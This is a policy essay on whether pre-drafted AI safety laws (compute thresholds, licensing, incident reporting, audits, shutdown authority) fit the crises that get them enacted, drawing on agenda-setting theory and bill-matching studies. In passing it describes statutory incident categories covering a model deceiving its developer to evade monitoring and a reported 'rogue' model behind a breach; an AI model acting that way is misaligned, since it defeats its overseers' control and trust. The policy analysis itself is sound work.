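# How well AI safety proposals drafted in advance fit the crises that enact them

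## What is drafted in advance and what it means to fit a crisis

AI safety policy covers laws and proposed laws that aim to keep the most capable AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Researchers, companies and legislators write many of these proposals well before any government wants them, and a proposal detailed enough to use may wait for years. When something goes wrong and voters want action, a legislature with little time turns to an existing text. The event that prompted it to act may have little to do with the danger the drafters feared.

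Suppose some policy researchers worry that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, so they draft a bill that bars companies from releasing powerful models without a government licence. The bill sits in committee for three years. Then a thief copies an unreleased model from a laboratory that was testing it, criminals use the copy to defraud thousands of people, and the bill becomes law within a month. What does the law do about theft, and what does it still do about biological weapons?

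American crisis laws often start from old texts. The Substack writer gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that existing proposals determine almost all of these laws' content. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of three pages that the US Treasury had drafted months earlier. Hand-picked examples cannot show how common the pattern is, and these two differ. The Treasury wrote its pages for a financial collapse and Congress used them in one, so a measure can be older than its crisis and still fit it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends that governments keep "off-the-shelf" agreements ready for an AI emergency. Its model is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, completed years before governments agreed to do so in 2016.

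### Five ready-made measures

Five measures recur in AI proposals. California, New York and Illinois have enacted some of them, and a bill in Congress would add another. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the state statutes as very similar in scope and substance.

A compute threshold is a legal line set by the number of calculations used to train a model. It determines which developers have legal duties but does not itself impose any. The California statute, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the line at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company that trains a model above the line is a "frontier developer", and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million has heavier duties. The legislature said it aimed to follow the most advanced systems without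 burdening smaller firms. A threshold of this kind therefore rests on the assumption that danger rises with the scale of training. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Under licensing, a company may not begin or continue an activity without official permission. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already operate under such rules, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early blueprint for governing the most capable models, argued that AI might eventually need them too. It distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. It proposed either licence only for models that could severely threaten public safety, because the burden on the systems of that time might have been disproportionate to the risk. It also warned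 that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate, partly because someone can steal or leak a model before its release.

What a licence does depends on its conditions. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing regime, notes that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny both spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. Matheny wanted guarantees of security before deployment. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed making a licence conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting, and letting the regulator audit applicants, so one measure would include several others. The state laws require less. From January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee to build or operate a frontier model in Illinois, which is closer to registration than to a judgement that the model is safe. Federal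 practice has moved closer to requiring permission, without a licensing statute. OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress reads the administration's later approval of a broad launch as formalising government sign-off.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority about specified failures within a set time. California allows 15 days after discovery. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows 72 hours from the point of reasonable belief. Both cut the time to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

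- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make the model what it is), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

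These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California's legislature wanted officials to learn of dangerous capabilities as they appear, but most of the list describes harm that has already happened.

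Only Illinois legally requires independent audits. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside firm every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documented protocols a company uses to manage catastrophic risk. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The audit is meant to catch a company that publishes a sound framework and then ignores it. The auditor compares the company's conduct with its commitments but has no duty to test the model, and the audit does not block a release. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also relies on audits by private firms after training, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* stresses that the bill would give no federal agency a veto before release.

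Shutdown authority is the legal power of an official to order a company to suspend, restrict or switch off a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order action in proportion to an incident. A company could ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and a company that defied it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one of the sponsors described the target as systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

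### Windows and focusing events

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available proposal and political will coincide, so that a measure can pass. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book described policymaking as three separate streams. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that one stream holds the problems competing for attention, another the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop, and the third the political conditions of the moment. While the window is open, "policy entrepreneurs", who invest time and money in a cause, tie their preferred solution to a current problem. A proposal drafted in advance is therefore ready before anyone knows which problem it will be used to address.

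A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The disaster-policy scholar Thomas Birkland has a stricter definition, set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). It also requires that the event be relatively rare, that its actual or possible harms be concentrated in a place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. The COVID-19 pandemic doesn't meet this definition, since experts had expected a pandemic and it spread across the world over months.

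Birkland's wording includes events that only reveal the possibility of future harm. An AI failure that injures nobody can therefore draw heavy news coverage and open a policy window, yet fall outside a reporting law that covers only death or injury. Legislators can thus be alarmed by events that their own definitions exclude, which is one reason to examine fit closely. Birkland (2018) gives another reason, writing that the idea that events hasten policies that address the "real" problems is appealing but "deserves careful consideration".

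### Testing the fit

Fit to the event is how far a measure would have prevented, limited or revealed the event that led to its adoption. It can be divided into four questions.

- Cause: would the measure, in force and obeyed, have prevented the event or limited the harm?
- Coverage: does it reach the actor and the system involved?
- Stage: does it apply at the point where the failure occurred, whether in training, in internal use (when a company runs a model inside its own walls, testing included) or after release?
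- Trigger: would the event have met the measure's legal conditions?

A reader with the statute and a good account of the event can usually answer the questions of coverage, stage and trigger, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The kill-switch bill covers only firms that offer a model to third parties and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so a developer with a stronger model and no customers would be exempt until the Secretary changed the definition. The bill's trigger also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which limits the stage at which the bill applies.

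The question of cause is harder to answer because it concerns what would have happened under different circumstances. A "no" on any other question makes a "no" on cause likely, but does not guarantee it. For example, a law that places a duty on a developer may lead it to demand better security from its contractors, even if the law never mentions them.

Fit to the intended risk, a separate matter, is how far the adopted measure still addresses the danger its drafters had in mind. A measure can serve its purpose well even if it doesn't address the event at all. Legislators can also defeat its purpose by rewriting it to fit the event exactly.

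The release licence would not have stopped the theft of the model, because the developer had not released it, only sent it out for tests, as a careful regulator would want. Coverage is partial. The law binds the developer, whose model is above the compute threshold, but not the laboratory that lost the copy, because the laboratory trained no model. The stage is wrong because the theft happened before release. Real statutes in California and Illinois draw the same boundary by defining "deploy" to exclude giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. The trigger also fails, because the licensing process starts with an application to release and nobody had applied.

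The law might even make another theft more likely. If applicants must show test results, more laboratories will hold copies of unreleased models, and each copy could be stolen. Whether this risk outweighs the value of the tests depends on how well the laboratories guard the copies, which a bill about release may not address.

The law still serves its original purpose, because a company that wants to release a model must show an official that the model will not help build a biological weapon. The damage, if any, would come from changes legislators make while adopting the law. Having promised a response to the theft, they may turn the licensing test into a security inspection, or assign it to an agency that investigates theft and employs no biologists. The law's poor fit with the theft would then have weakened its fit with the risk it was written for. If they pass the text unchanged, the harm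 is mostly that the public wrongly believes the law protects against theft.

Other measures fit the same facts differently. A development licence with security conditions, which *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested as a complement, would apply at the right stage, and it might have prevented the theft if its conditions extended to outside laboratories. A reporting duty on the Illinois model would also fit the stage, because it applies at any stage. It would prevent nothing, though an early warning could limit the harm by alerting banks and police. But the duty falls on the developer, and its trigger for stolen weights requires death or bodily injury. Thousands of people could lose their savings without triggering the duty, unless the losses were large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

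### Introduced, enacted, effective

Accounts of crisis lawmaking often fail to distinguish between a bill introduced after an event, a law enacted after it, and a law that works. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts by asking why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas. The FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of advanced AI, had no legal force when it entered the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its only action that day as referral to committees.

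The date a bill is announced or introduced may not show when its provisions were written. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran announced the kill-switch bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue in a security test, according to Rozen (2026), *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. But the draft is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that this was three days before the AI company Hugging Face reported the resulting intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. The sponsors were therefore citing the breach in support of a text that already existed. In Illinois, the AI provisions are newer than the bill that contains them. The bill entered the state senate in January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial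 Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records that at that point it made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans.

DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is no evidence that policymakers learned from the disaster, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes without examining how well they work. Chatham House also finds that crises do not guarantee progress on governance or good practice.

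Evidence that a law works must come from after it takes effect and show that companies comply, that officials act on the information they receive, and that the danger falls. Little of that evidence exists yet for the state AI laws. California's requirement to summarize critical safety incidents begins in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits start a year later. Even then, the laws' effect on the rarest dangers will be hard to judge, because several years without a catastrophe are likely under a good law and quite possible under a useless one.

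## Theories of why ready-made measures meet unrelated crises

In the example of the stolen model, legislators passed a licensing law in response to a danger it was not written for. Several theories of policymaking treat such mismatches as ordinary rather than as bad luck, because the people who work out measures and the people who raise problems act separately and on different schedules. The theories disagree about how loosely measures are tied to problems, and so about how good a fit to expect.

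### Problems and solutions as separate streams

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described organisations, mainly universities, in which goals conflict, members only partly understand how the organisation works, and participants come and go. They argued that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive in these organisations largely independently of one another. They pictured each occasion as a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to have. A solution can therefore come before the problem it is used for, as when a manufacturer builds a computer and somebody later decides that the payroll office needs one.

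"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes a computer simulation in which ten decision makers faced ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Each problem attached to a choice made that choice harder to complete, and in every period people and problems moved to whichever available choice looked closest to completion. Decision makers could complete a choice by "resolution", working on the attached problems until they solved them, by "oversight", deciding quickly while the problems were attached elsewhere, or by "flight", deciding after the problems had moved to another choice.

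Across 324 simulation runs with different structures and workloads, an average of 1.0 of the ten choices was still open at the end, and 12.3 of the twenty problems were unsolved. Under the lightest workload, the decision makers had three times the energy they needed to solve every problem but still made 45% of their choices by flight or oversight. Where the simulated organisation ranked its choices by importance, the important choices were less likely than the unimportant ones to resolve any problem.

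Flight, in which a problem moves from one decision to another, can also happen in a legislature. Suppose a committee's bill responding to the theft of an AI model stalls over how to police outside laboratories. The senators who care about theft move their provisions to a banking bill. The original bill then passes easily but does nothing about theft. On this theory, how well a measure fits the event depends mostly on timing, and the fit is usually poor.

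The simulation supports that conclusion less strongly than its results appear to. It represents all solutions with one fixed coefficient that reduces the effect of everyone's effort, so it can measure how many problems stay unsolved but not how often people attach the wrong solution to a problem. Cohen and colleagues also accepted that content, relevance and competence partly control the matching. A legislature, with its fixed procedures and party discipline, is probably more orderly than the universities they studied.

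Kingdon kept the separate streams but added an account of how solutions develop. In passages that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces, he compares specialists' ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts try out proposals over lunch, in articles, at hearings and in bills that they do not expect to pass. They revise the proposals after criticism and try again, a process he calls "softening up" that can take years. Most ideas fade, and those that last tend to be technically workable and acceptable to the specialists. Neither quality has much to do with how well a proposal will fit a future crisis, which specialists cannot select for because the crisis has not happened yet.

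Once a window opens, the choice of measure falls to policy entrepreneurs, who in Kingdon's words "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable new solution, so anyone who starts drafting after the event will probably be too late. But an entrepreneur still has to persuade legislators that the old proposal answers the new problem, and a rival may have one that answers it better. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts a somewhat better fit than the garbage can model does, especially where specialists have produced many different drafts.

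The handbook chapter *The garbage can model* says the model is better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why. The model's explanations rest on temporary conditions, such as problems that "get hot" and solutions that become fashionable and then go stale, as the flat tax did. Such explanations give only a rough guide to what a particular law will contain.

### What events and promoters add

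Birkland's theory of focusing events concerns attention and doesn't specify which remedy follows. His definition suggests one way a law could fit a crisis badly. If the harm falls on a particular place or community, legislators learn a great deal about the victims and much less about the cause, which investigators may take months to establish. A law could then name the technology involved and protect the people affected, even though it would not have prevented the event.

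An event also weakens a proposal's opponents. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper on preparing for an AI crisis, describes focusing events as shocks that create enough urgency to overcome vetoes and that temporarily upset the usual concentrations of power. This helps every proposal on the subject, whether or not it deals with what went wrong. An opponent who could have blocked a licensing bill before the event may be unable to block it afterwards, even if licensing is irrelevant to the event.

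Some groups specialize in supplying a particular remedy. In *How Solutions Chase Problems*, Béland and Howlett use the term "instrument constituency" for a network of academics, consultants, officials and business people committed to one policy tool. They distinguish these networks from the experts who define problems and from the political coalitions that fight for legislation. Jan-Peter Voss and Arno Simons had earlier found one around emissions trading, and Béland and Howlett looked for others in social policy.

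One of Béland and Howlett's cases is social insurance, in which workers' payroll contributions help pay for their benefits. The American Association for Labor Legislation, founded in 1905, promoted it as an answer to problems from illness to unemployment. Their other case is pension privatisation, which replaces guaranteed public pensions with individual savings accounts. Chile's military government adopted it in the early 1980s. Sympathetic economists then recommended it elsewhere, often regardless of how well a country's existing pensions were working, and the World Bank joined them in 1994. Supporters later presented the accounts as an answer to the cost of ageing populations. Béland and Howlett conclude that it may be normal for solutions to precede their problems. Two cases cannot establish that, and they say they chose these to show that networks promoting particular policies exist,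 without making strict causal arguments.

Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, reviewed 17 case studies of instrument constituencies, the networks that promote a particular policy tool. In Britain, promoters of social investment kept much the same tools for two decades while changing the problems they were meant to solve. Mexican officials began paying for ecosystem conservation as an environmental measure and later presented the payments as a way to reduce poverty. German support for regional business clusters began as regional development policy and later became a policy for internationally competitive research. These studies show that existing measures do get attached to new problems, but not how often, because Piross selected articles that featured the concept in the title or abstract. Piross also left out an Italian study that had found no such network,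 because it gave little detail on the theory's propositions.

If this theory is right, a measure's fit to the event is almost incidental, and a poor fit may last because a tool in use creates jobs, databases, agencies and consulting work that give more people reason to defend it. Piross also warns of "oversupply", in which experts who concentrate on one tool stop exploring alternatives.

The theory fits AI safety proposals less clearly. Many of their drafters started from a danger, such as a model that helps to make weapons, and arrived at licences or audits later, so they look more like the experts who define problems. Such a group can become a network of promoters over time, though, and annual audits in Illinois will give auditing firms a commercial reason to keep the requirement whether or not it proves useful.

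### The case for preparing early

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas "lying around". He thought the task of people like him was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until politics made them possible.

Wilkinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to international AI rules. They consider binding coordination nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China each put national advantage ahead of cooperation and companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules. A crisis could briefly change that. Governments would then produce rules of some kind, and their quality would depend heavily on earlier preparation. The paper therefore recommends treaty frameworks made of separate modules, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Modules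 should improve fit, since negotiators could adopt only the parts that match the event.

Their evidence comes from three earlier crises chosen for their variety: the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring systems. This supports preparing people and organisations more clearly than preparing legal texts, because an institute that can investigate AI failures is useful after almost any failure, while a finished bill covers only what its drafters thought of.

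Some people in AI policy are preparing for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue in the world. They want every organisation in the field to keep a checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. Each organisation should then use the checklist to identify what it lacks now, such as contacts among congressional staff. They argue that officials in an emergency have no time to think and fall back on what they already know. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, had spent much of his academic career studying financial panics. Advocates of the checklists expect to guess the crisis wrongly but still think an imperfect plan is better than none.

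Old knowledge can also badly mislead officials. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law and also went to war with Iraq, an enemy it already knew.

### The case against relying on a crisis

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht compares advocates who wait for an AI disaster with the French defence planners of the 1930s. German rearmament alarmed the planners, but they responded by hurrying to complete the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications suited to an infantry assault like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went round it through the Ardennes.

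Leicht doubts that useful shocks will come at all. Safeguards may stop casual misuse, so the first serious harm comes from a determined, well-resourced group and is already very large. Job losses may be too gradual to make headlines, and near misses attract little interest. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face counts partly against him, because it was far short of a catastrophe and members of Congress were announcing bills within days. But it was an actual intrusion, so not quite a near miss.

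He also thinks that people may not recognise an AI disaster as one. A cyberattack carried out with AI may look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and officials may respond by tightening the security of power grids and hospitals. Investigators might establish AI's role only after public interest had passed. In a pandemic, a pathogen spreads much faster than information about its origin. Policy would then improve in the area where the harm occurred but would not affect AI developers.

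If the public does blame AI, the first event may still concern the wrong subject. Developers have strong incentives to prevent the largest harms, so the first to occur may be smaller, such as a faked video of a politician that causes a stock market panic. A wave of redundancies would bring unions and employers into the policy debate ahead of specialists in catastrophic risk. Leicht expects the first event to matter most. By the time a more relevant one occurs, politicians will have taken positions and passed laws, and they may consider the issue settled. The legal scholar Roberta Romano made a related complaint about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American corporate law passed after the Enron scandal.

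Supporters of preparation can reply that if careful drafters stay away, legislators will still act, using somebody else's draft that may fit no better and may protect nobody. On this view, the Maginot Line shows the danger of preparing for a single scenario. Leicht himself wants better preparation, and his suggestions don't depend on predicting the crisis. He proposes building more capacity to trace harms to AI quickly enough to act while the political window is still open, and forming alliances with unions and AI ethicists so that specialists in frontier AI have partners whichever issue comes up first.

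That answers part of the objection, though a busy legislator who has a finished bill is still less likely to commission another. However, the claim that there is only one chance looks too strong. In Béland and Howlett's account, American social insurance began with old-age insurance in 1935, gained Medicare in 1965 and underwent major amendments in 1983. Congress had several chances to change the system, but the 1983 amendments preserved its basic structure. Later legislators may find it much easier to adjust a measure than to replace it.

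### A toy comparison

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose an event has opened a policy window, and legislators can either pass a measure drafted in advance or wait for one written for the event.

- The ready measure fits the event with probability *q*. It is worth *B* if it fits and *b* if it does not.
- A misfit also costs *L* in lock-in, which is the value lost because the measure makes a better one harder to pass later.
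- A tailored measure would be worth *B*, but drafters finish it in time only with probability *r*. Otherwise legislators pass nothing.

The ready measure is the better bet when

*qB* + (1 − *q*)(*b* − *L*) > *rB*.

Let *q* = 0.4, *r* = 0.2, *B* = 100 and *b* = 20. The tailored measure has an expected value of 20. The ready one has an expected value of 52 − 0.6*L*, so it wins as long as *L* is below about 53. At that point a misfit does considerably more harm than good, with a net value of about −33. Rearranging the inequality gives the general threshold, *L* = *b* + (*q* − *r*)*B*/(1 − *q*), which is sensitive to the probabilities:

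| Chance that the ready measure fits (*q*) | Chance that a tailored one is ready in time (*r*) | Lock-in cost at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 53 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 120 |

A wider range of drafts would raise *q*, and faster drafting would raise *r*. The value of a misfit, *b*, depends on how well it fits the risk it was written for. The licensing law in the stolen-model example would still be useful against biological weapons. If that made *b* equal to 60, the threshold would rise to 93.

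Leicht's worry that there will be only one chance corresponds to a large *L*. Suppose a later event would produce a fitting measure worth 100 with probability *p* if the misfit were not enacted, and enacting it rules this out completely. Then *L* is 100*p*, and waiting is better if *p* exceeds about 0.53. If Congress can amend the first law fairly easily, *L* is much smaller.

The calculation also assumes that legislators pass the ready measure whether or not it fits. If they could instead recognise a misfit, reject it and wait, the ready measure in the original example would be worth 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, however large *L* is, because they would never lock in a misfit. Having a draft cannot hurt legislators who are able to reject it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether legislators in a crisis can recognise a misfit and are willing to wait, which the garbage can model gives reason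 to doubt.

### Three predictions

If the theories are broadly right, most of the content of a law passed after a crisis should come from existing drafts. A researcher can check this by tracing each provision to bills, reports or statutes that predate the event. The theories would be weaker if drafters wrote most of the provisions afterwards, from the facts of the case. Old material can still fit a crisis well. The 2008 bank rescue, for example, drew on a plan that the Treasury had prepared that April for a financial panic.

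The garbage can model predicts a loose fit between a law and the event that prompted it. Checking a series of laws for cause, coverage, stage and trigger should often show that full compliance would have done little about the event. The fairest test compares each law with the drafts that legislators passed over. If legislators regularly chose the closest match available, Kingdon's account of competing policy entrepreneurs explains the result better than the garbage can model does. Researchers also need to allow for hindsight, because they usually know what caused the event and legislators may not have known.

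Provisions that did not match the event should still be in force years later, with little amendment, even after investigators have established what went wrong. This is a bad sign only if the provisions also do little about the risk they were written for, since otherwise there is good reason to keep them. Prompt repeal or thorough rewriting would count against the prediction. Pension privatisation gives some reason to expect exceptions. Its promoters kept campaigning after the mid-2000s, but fewer governments adopted it, and the World Bank had become more critical of the idea.

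## Statistical and survey studies of laws passed after crises

If crisis laws consist mostly of older drafts, their text should show the borrowing. Legislatures publish almost every bill, and political scientists have built tools that search thousands of them for shared passages. Counts of these matches are good evidence that lawmakers reuse text, but much weaker evidence about whether the reused text suits the crisis.

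### How text matching works

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for earlier versions of provisions in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. They searched for shared "policy ideas", which they defined narrowly as statutory language stating what governments, companies or citizens may or must do, such as the Act's rule that employers must give nursing mothers reasonable break time.

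They split all 28,891 versions of bills from the 2009–10 Congress into 119,704 sections. Comparing every section with every other would have taken 7.2 billion comparisons, so the program kept only the pairs that shared at least five runs of ten words, about 1.6 million in all. It then applied the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the best-matching passage in each pair and ignores the rest of both sections. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1. Where one text has extra words, the program subtracts 5 points for the gap and another 0.5 for each extra character.

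Wilkerson and colleagues labelled 3,400 matched passages by hand to learn what score signals a shared idea, and settled on a threshold of 1,046 points. An exact copy must run to at least 524 characters, or roughly 85 words, to count, so the program misses a one-sentence rule copied word for word. Small edits hardly affect the score. A copied passage of 600 characters scores 1,200, and changing a deadline in it from "15 days" to "72 hours" lowers the score by about 20 points, so the program still reports a match although the new deadline is a fifth as long.

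The program found 97% of the shared ideas that people had identified, but only 65% of the passages it flagged contained one. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, such as clauses that set up commissions or require reports. Wilkerson and colleagues later improved the filter but still expected some errors.

### What the matches show

Of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched a section in one of more than 200 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Some of them were committee versions of the same reform, so a better measure of older material is the 124 sections (29%) that matched bills published before the first committee version. Some of these older sections had little to do with insurance. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had worked on nursing home transparency since the late 1990s, and his provisions became law as part of the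 Act, although he voted against it.

The Affordable Care Act was not a response to a sudden event, but the same Congress also passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Dodd-Frank had 266 matches with earlier bills, more than any other law except the Affordable Care Act. The matches show that legislators assembled the law from other bills, but they don't test the prediction about old drafts. That Congress first met in January 2009, months after the crash, so every bill in the comparison was written after it. To find out how much of the law predates the crisis, a researcher would have to search bills from earlier Congresses, think-tank reports and drafts from trade associations.

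Matching text also can't establish who copied whom. Dodd-Frank went through several published versions, and an early one may have inspired the bills it resembles. Wilkerson and colleagues had less trouble with the Affordable Care Act because its text entered the Senate late, when it replaced the contents of a short, unrelated bill.

Casas, Denny and Wilkerson then asked how often a whole bill, which they called a "hitchhiker", becomes law inside another one. They report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that hitchhikers made up about half of all bills enacted over two decades. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), they conclude that lawmaking is less partisan and less hierarchical than it seems when scholars credit only a law's official sponsor. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues studied thirty years of laws in *Effective Lawmaking Behind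 the Scenes* and found that more bills now pass inside other measures than on their own.

These results only partly support the theories of crisis lawmaking. They confirm that proposals regularly become law in bills about something else, but Congress normally works this way, and none of the three counts separates laws passed after crises from the rest. An old provision in a crisis law may be no more remarkable than one in the annual defence bill. It also follows that an AI measure could pass in a defence bill without any incident to prompt it.

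Old text does not necessarily fit a crisis poorly, as the 2008 bank rescue shows. A matching program measures how similar two documents are, but fit depends on how a provision relates to an event, so someone still has to compare the provision with the facts. A provision's age is also hard to measure from text. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, point out that existing methods miss paraphrase and reordering, which are common in legal drafting, so an old idea in new words can look new.

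### Borrowing in AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, is the largest comparison of AI bills. It compares 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that organisations offer to legislators. One reportedly came from the human resources company Workday, another from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the third from the American Legislative Exchange Council. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences closely matched the bill's text.

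Only about two dozen bills qualified. The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee's template almost section by section but left out its title on data security. Such an omission matters for fit because a later event may call for the missing part. Bills resembling Workday's template became rarer in 2025, possibly because of critical press coverage the year before.

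Legislators may borrow text for AI bills more often than the low total suggests. The study compared bills with only three templates, which are a small part of what circulates, and none of them is a proposal about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Pham and colleagues also trimmed the longest bills to the passages around their keywords, which could hide some matches. The sample ends more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show how legislators borrowed once they had an incident to respond to.

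Eunji Emily Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another instead of with templates. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own state's bills in a later session or filing duplicates in the same one, and copying between states was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that states that do copy mostly take definitions. Its collection is the same size and covers the same years, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

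The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois look more coordinated than other state AI legislation. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set and notes that the Great American AI Act builds on them, though this is based on a reading of a few statutes, without measurement. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes legislators elsewhere choosing selectively among AI risks as they draft bills.

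If states mostly copy definitions, the copying may matter more than the small number of copied words suggests, because definitions determine which companies a law covers and which events trigger its duties. A state that copies another's definition of a critical safety incident also copies its omissions. Legislatures may copy more when they are short of time and staff. Research on earlier state policies found that less professional legislatures, which have shorter sessions and fewer staff, tend to borrow text with fewer changes, and a crisis leaves any legislature short of time.

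### Attention after disasters

Birkland studied an earlier step, whether a disaster moves its subject up the agenda, by counting news stories and congressional testimony after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These counts show whether an event got attention, but judging lasting change also requires following what Congress enacted and whether agencies carried it out.

Nuclear accidents that drew wide attention have led to very different rules. The Substack newsletter theoptionspace compared several to examine whether "warning shots", events that make an extreme risk seem real, lead to international agreements. Chernobyl in 1986 led to two binding conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum rating on the international scale but led only to a non-binding action plan. Some 140,000 people fled their homes after the partial meltdown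 at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led to major reforms in American regulation but no treaty.

The newsletter attributes the difference to five conditions: capable institutions, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and an available solution. With so few cases, chosen partly because people in AI governance often cite them, nobody can tell which of the five matter most. The nuclear cases do show that a good fit can arise in two ways.

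One of the Chernobyl conventions requires early notification of an accident. This dealt directly with the Soviet government's silence, which lasted until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, though it would not have prevented the explosion itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft the convention quickly because it already employed both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and because the Soviet Union was a member. In the toy comparison, a prepared institution had raised *r*, the chance of finishing a tailored measure in time.

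Reused measures also fitted well. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators around the world copied the arrangement after Chernobyl. It could probably be transferred because it had come out of a similar accident.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley dispute

Scholars have argued longest over recycled measures in the case of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that its rules on corporate governance were old proposals that existing research did not support. She examined four of them:

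- a public company's audit committee, the part of its board that oversees the accounts, must consist entirely of independent directors;
- a company's auditor may not sell it a wide range of other services;
- a company may not lend money to its executives;
- executives must personally certify the financial statements.

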